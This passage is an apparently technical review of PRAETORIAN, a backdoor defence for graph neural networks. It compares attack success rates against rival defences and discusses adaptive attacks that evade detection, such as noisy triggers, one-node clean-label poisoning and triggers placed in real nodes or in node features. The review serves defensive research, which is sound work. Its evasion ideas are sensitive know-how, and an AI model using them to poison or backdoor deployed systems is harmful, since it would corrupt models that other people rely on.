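2. A statistical test checks whether the scores of the labelled nodes form two separate groups. If they don't, the defender keeps the normally trained model.
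3. The defender looks for the largest gap between neighbouring scores within the top 10% of labelled nodes, and treats the nodes above the gap as suspects.
4. The defender groups the suspects by label and discards any group with fewer than five nodes. If one group remains, the defender extends it down the list until several nodes in a row have other labels.
5. Around each remaining group, the defender looks for trigger nodes with scores at least as high as the group's lowest.

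If the highest scores were 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 8.1, 3.2 and 3.0, the cutoff would fall after the fourth node, leaving four suspects. Step 4 requires at least five, so the defender would take no action.

The minimum of five is meant to exclude isolated clean nodes with high scores. It also means that an attacker who poisons four nodes per target class can be caught only if clean nodes bring the count to five. Such a small attack may not work, but every test used at least 10 poisoned nodes. Step 2 is meant to prevent false alarms on clean graphs, but the published tables include no results for the defence on a clean graph.

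### Why removing the suspects was not enough

The defender finally trains a new model to minimise

Σ ℓ( f(v), y(v) ) over the remaining labelled nodes − Σ ℓ( f(v), t ) over the suspected poisoned nodes and trigger nodes

where t is the target class. The first sum is ordinary training on the graph without the suspects. The second makes the model unlearn the link between trigger and target class. RIGBD trains against poisoned nodes in a similar way, but PRAETORIAN also includes the trigger nodes themselves.

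When Yang and colleagues removed the suspects and retrained without the second sum, ASR still averaged 66.07%, compared with 85.01% without any defence. One likely reason is that some triggers, including DPGBA's, can change the predictions of even a model trained on clean data.

The detector also missed some poisoned nodes. It found 88.85% of those poisoned by GTA on OGB-arxiv, which leaves about 63 in the training data. GTA had some success on that graph with only 80 poisoned nodes. But missed nodes can't be the whole explanation, because the detector found every node that GTA and DPGBA poisoned on Flickr. The researchers published only an average for this variant, so how much each cause contributed is unclear.

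Unlearning therefore accounts for most of the fall in ASR, but it depends on accurate detection. In another test on Pubmed, the researchers flagged a fixed share of the most suspicious nodes instead of using the cutoff. Flagging the top 1% caught 97% of the poisoned nodes, but fewer than a fifth of the flagged nodes were poisoned, and ASR was still 65.84% with unlearning.

### The price of a stronger attack

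The clearest measurements of how much stealth an attacker gives up for success come from tests of DPGBA on Cora. The first two result columns are for the model without a defence.

| Poisoned nodes | Trigger size | ASR | Clean accuracy | ASR after PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 74.81% | 82.96% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 2 | 86.17% | 82.67% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 3 | 92.44% | 82.00% | 0.61% |
| 10 | 4 | 95.48% | 80.47% | 0.70% |
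| 10 | 5 | 97.30% | 79.26% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 3 | 96.61% | 80.74% | 0.00% |
| 40 | 3 | 94.70% | 80.67% | 0.09% |
| 80 | 3 | 97.39% | 80.00% | 0.00% |
| 160 | 3 | 98.70% | 78.12% | 0.00% |

Enlarging the trigger from one node to three raised ASR by 17.6 points and lowered accuracy by one point, while going from three to five raised ASR by only 4.9 points and lowered accuracy by 2.7. Poisoning 16 times as many nodes was similarly inefficient, raising ASR by 6.3 points and lowering accuracy by 3.9.

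Small differences in the table mean little. In the main experiment, the same attack with 10 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers had an ASR of 94.35% and a clean accuracy of 80.67%, so repeating the measurement changed ASR by 1.9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.3. The overall trends are larger than this, but differences between neighbouring rows often aren't.

The larger budgets are also extreme for a graph as small as Cora. If a tenth of its nodes have genuine labels, 160 poisoned nodes make up 37% of all labelled nodes. On Flickr, Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw no significant change in clean accuracy between 40 and 200 poisoned nodes, but even 200 is only 2% or 3% of the labelled nodes there. The loss of clean accuracy on Cora may therefore depend more on the share of labels the attacker corrupts than on the number of poisoned nodes.

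Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from the test itself, because the triggers attached to half of the test nodes can disturb the predictions for clean nodes nearby. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on a clean graph was only 66.15% accurate on a graph that contained triggers. A fraudster who attaches one trigger to one account would do far less damage of this kind. Measuring clean accuracy on a test graph without triggers would show how much of the loss comes from the poisoned training data.

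### The main results

PRAETORIAN reduced ASR to an average of 0.55% across four attacks (SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) and four graphs. The highest ASR was 3.67%, for UGBA on Pubmed. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, compared with 69.45% for models trained on clean graphs. The defence detected 94.57% of the poisoned nodes and 91.20% of the trigger nodes, with precision above 98% for both.

The average accuracy does not show one large loss, which occurred with GTA on Cora. There the defended model was 76.89% accurate, against 83.56% for a clean model. Most of that loss came from the attack, since the undefended model was only 75.85% accurate. In the DPGBA paper, accuracy on Cora was 83.6% after the same attack with the same number of poisoned nodes. Yang and colleagues say they tuned the attacks for strong performance, which may have made GTA more destructive here and easier to notice.

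PRAETORIAN is also slow. Calculating the scores took 43 seconds on Cora, nearly 12 minutes on Pubmed and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv.

### Why the older defences did so much worse

In the same experiment, the average ASR was 35.05% after GNNGuard, 53.19% after outlier detection, 55.40% after RIGBD and 62.33% after similarity pruning. Several of these figures conflict with earlier work. The next table gives the ASR of GTA after outlier detection in four papers, each named by the method it introduced.

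| Graph | DPGBA paper | RIGBD paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 0.04% | 59.56% | 98.49% |
| Pubmed | 0% | 0.03% | 40.00% | 94.85% |
| Flickr | 0% | 2.12% | 0% | 0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The most important difference is when the defence acts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted outliers before training and again at test time, so they also removed the triggers attached to test nodes. Yang and colleagues applied outlier detection and pruning only during training, although they acknowledge that both can also work at test time. This left the test triggers in place, and GTA's extreme features may change the predictions of even a model that never trained on them. Restricting defences to training does not weaken PRAETORIAN, which acts only then.

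Pruning shows the same pattern. GTA's ASR on Cora after pruning was 58.40% in the PRAETORIAN paper, but 17.63% in the RIGBD paper and 20.59% in the CoGBD paper.

Timing doesn't explain everything, because outlier detection still stopped GTA on Flickr and OGB-arxiv when it acted only during training. On OGB-arxiv, however, clean accuracy was then 38.90%, compared with 62.66% without a defence. The DPGBA paper reports 64.9% for the same combination. Yang and colleagues say they tuned every rival defence on validation data, but tuning that gave weight to accuracy should have rejected a setting that lowered it by 24 points.

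Another possible cause of the figures in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, the CoGBD paper, is the limit on how many nodes are deleted. The paper's tests on Cora used 40 poisoned nodes with three trigger nodes each, or 120 in total. Deleting the usual 3% of nodes would remove about 69, too few to eliminate every trigger node. But the limit can't be the only cause, because UGBA used just as many trigger nodes and its success rate fell to 0% in the same tests.

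The results for RIGBD are harder to reconcile. This table shows the ASR of DPGBA after RIGBD.

| Graph | RIGBD paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% | 12.40% | 75.48% |
| Pubmed | 0.03% | 1.61% | 95.88% |
| Flickr | 0% | 9.81% | 85.66% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0.02% | 61.48% |

On Cora and Pubmed, Yang and colleagues used only a quarter as many poisoned nodes as the other two papers, and they suggest that RIGBD fails against weaker attacks. They report that UGBA's ASR after RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44% when they cut the number of poisoned nodes from 40 to 10. But they also lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so the test doesn't show which change raised the ASR. Zhang and colleagues had also found that RIGBD worked with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora. All three papers used the same number of poisoned nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, so that number can't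 explain why their results differ on those datasets.

The PRAETORIAN paper offers a second explanation, which concerns stronger attacks. A dense trigger may keep enough edges to still work after RIGBD deletes some at random. This could apply to DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, where three edges attached the trigger and RIGBD would delete all three in only an eighth of its rounds. The explanation fits GTA less well, because RIGBD left GTA with an ASR of 94.64% on OGB-arxiv even though the same paper describes GTA's triggers there as single nodes.

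The CoGBD paper found that RIGBD kept ASR below 15% on every graph against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. That is worse than the near-zero figures in the RIGBD paper but far from a general failure. RIGBD probably works against these attacks in their usual form but is sensitive to some setting that nobody has isolated. Running every defence on the same saved copies of the poisoned graphs would show whether this is right.

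### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues tried five kinds of adaptive attack. The table shows four of them. Each one-node attack in the table used 10 poisoned nodes.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Poisoned nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-node clean-label DPGBA | 53.74% | 18.09% | 28% |
| One-node clean-label UGBA | 92.18% | 6.76% | 84% |
| One-node clean-label, both methods combined | 21.57% | 13.91% | 20% |
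| DPGBA trained against PRAETORIAN's own model | 98.09% | 0% | 94% |
| Weak triggers in training, full triggers at test time | 85.26% | 0% | 88% |
| Several target classes, DPGBA | 90.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Several target classes, UGBA | 96.0% | 2.2% | 96% |

The one-node clean-label attacks weaken both scores. A single trigger node can't be reconstructed from other trigger nodes, and hiding it changes little when the poisoned node already belongs to the target class. Using more poisoned nodes or larger triggers did not help the attacker. The DPGBA version's ASR after the defence fell to 0.44% with 40 poisoned nodes instead of 10, and to 0.09% with two-node triggers.

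The 18.1% maximum comes from an attack that succeeded only about half the time without a defence. Some of the remaining success may not come from a backdoor, given how often DPGBA's ordinary three-node triggers sway a clean Cora model's predictions. The test therefore provides little evidence about a stronger clean-label attack such as BA-Logic. BA-Logic's dominant triggers should raise the external score, but the correct labels should lower it. Yang and colleagues adapted UGBA and DPGBA because they knew of no public code for attacks designed to be clean-label.

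The attack trained against PRAETORIAN's own model ended with an ASR of 0%, but two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped detection at first. The defender found them only because the third node's high score spread to its neighbours. An attacker who learned this would try the same training with one-node triggers, which the tests did not cover. But the attack was conspicuous because clean accuracy fell to 71.56% before the defence and 68.07% after it.

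In the test with weak training triggers, the attacker deleted most trigger nodes from the training graph and shrank the features of the rest. This targets a gap in the theorem, which concerns the influence of the full trigger, while the defender sees only the weakened one. In the most extreme version, the attacker deleted 90% of the trigger nodes and shrank the remaining features to about 9% of their strength on average. PRAETORIAN found 65% of the poisoned nodes and still reduced ASR from 72.91% to 0%. But the attack used SBA's random triggers, which are easier to defeat than learned ones.

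### Noisy triggers

The fifth attack is the only one that clearly got past the defence. The attacker adds random noise to the features of each trigger node, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, so that no node helps to predict another. The attacker also poisons only correctly labelled nodes and links each one to every node of its trigger.

On Cora, ASR after the defence stayed below 20% with up to 40 poisoned nodes. Reaching 80% took at least 80 poisoned nodes or a very large trigger, and clean accuracy then fell by 10 points or more. The paper bases on these results its claim that an attacker must choose between a low success rate and a large loss of accuracy.

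The same paper's results on Pubmed are much less favourable to that claim. The attacker reached 80% attack success with either 640 poisoned nodes or 50-node triggers, and accuracy fell by only about two points, which a defender could easily miss. On both graphs, the triggers attached to test nodes may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

These attacks are still far from stealthy. The 640 nodes equal about a third of Pubmed's genuine labels, and a poisoned node with 50 new neighbours stands out on a graph where nodes average between four and five neighbours. Yang and colleagues note that a simple check of each node's number of neighbours would expose such triggers. An outlier detector should also find the noise. Yang and colleagues' broader point, that evading PRAETORIAN makes an attack visible in some other way, holds for this attack.

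But random noise is a crude way to vary the trigger nodes. A more capable attacker could train many weak trigger nodes to look ordinary, have little in common and each push the prediction slightly towards the target class, like the twenty nodes in the invented example. The tests include no such attack, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The defence's own designers also created all of the adaptive attacks, and they had less reason than an outsider to keep improving them.

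### Attacks missing from the tests

SPEAR is the most obvious omission, because both of PRAETORIAN's scores may miss it. The external score measures only how a node affects its neighbours, but SPEAR puts its trigger in the poisoned node's own features. Those features fit the neighbourhood badly, which makes them hard to reconstruct from the surrounding graph. PRAETORIAN would therefore give the node a low internal score and treat it as less suspicious than a clean one. CoGBD flags large reconstruction errors and largely stopped SPEAR, so a defender might benefit from running both defences. The CoGBD paper did not include PRAETORIAN in its comparison.

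An attacker could also use an existing node as the trigger. The attack by Chen and colleagues creates no artificial nodes and activates the backdoor with a single new connection. Suppose the trigger node has 100 neighbours, of which five are poisoned. If hiding the trigger node changes the prediction for each poisoned node by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, its external score is only 0.15. A trigger node attached to a single poisoned node would score 3. The internal score might not expose the trigger node either, since its features are genuine.

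Other recent attacks look easier to catch. Liu and Li reuse a small pool of triggers across many poisoned nodes, which should produce high internal scores. BadGCL (Li and colleagues, November 2026) learns one trigger for all of its poisoned nodes, so it should also produce high scores. But its attacker also controls the first stage of training, and a defence that cleans training data cannot help someone who receives a finished model and never sees that data.

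The choice of graphs also matters, because three of the four are citation networks and none records payments or user accounts, which a fraudster would target. Yang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN could flag genuine nodes with unusual influence, such as highly connected ones or members of a small minority. Unlearning would then make the model less accurate for those nodes, and average accuracy over all clean nodes might not show the drop.
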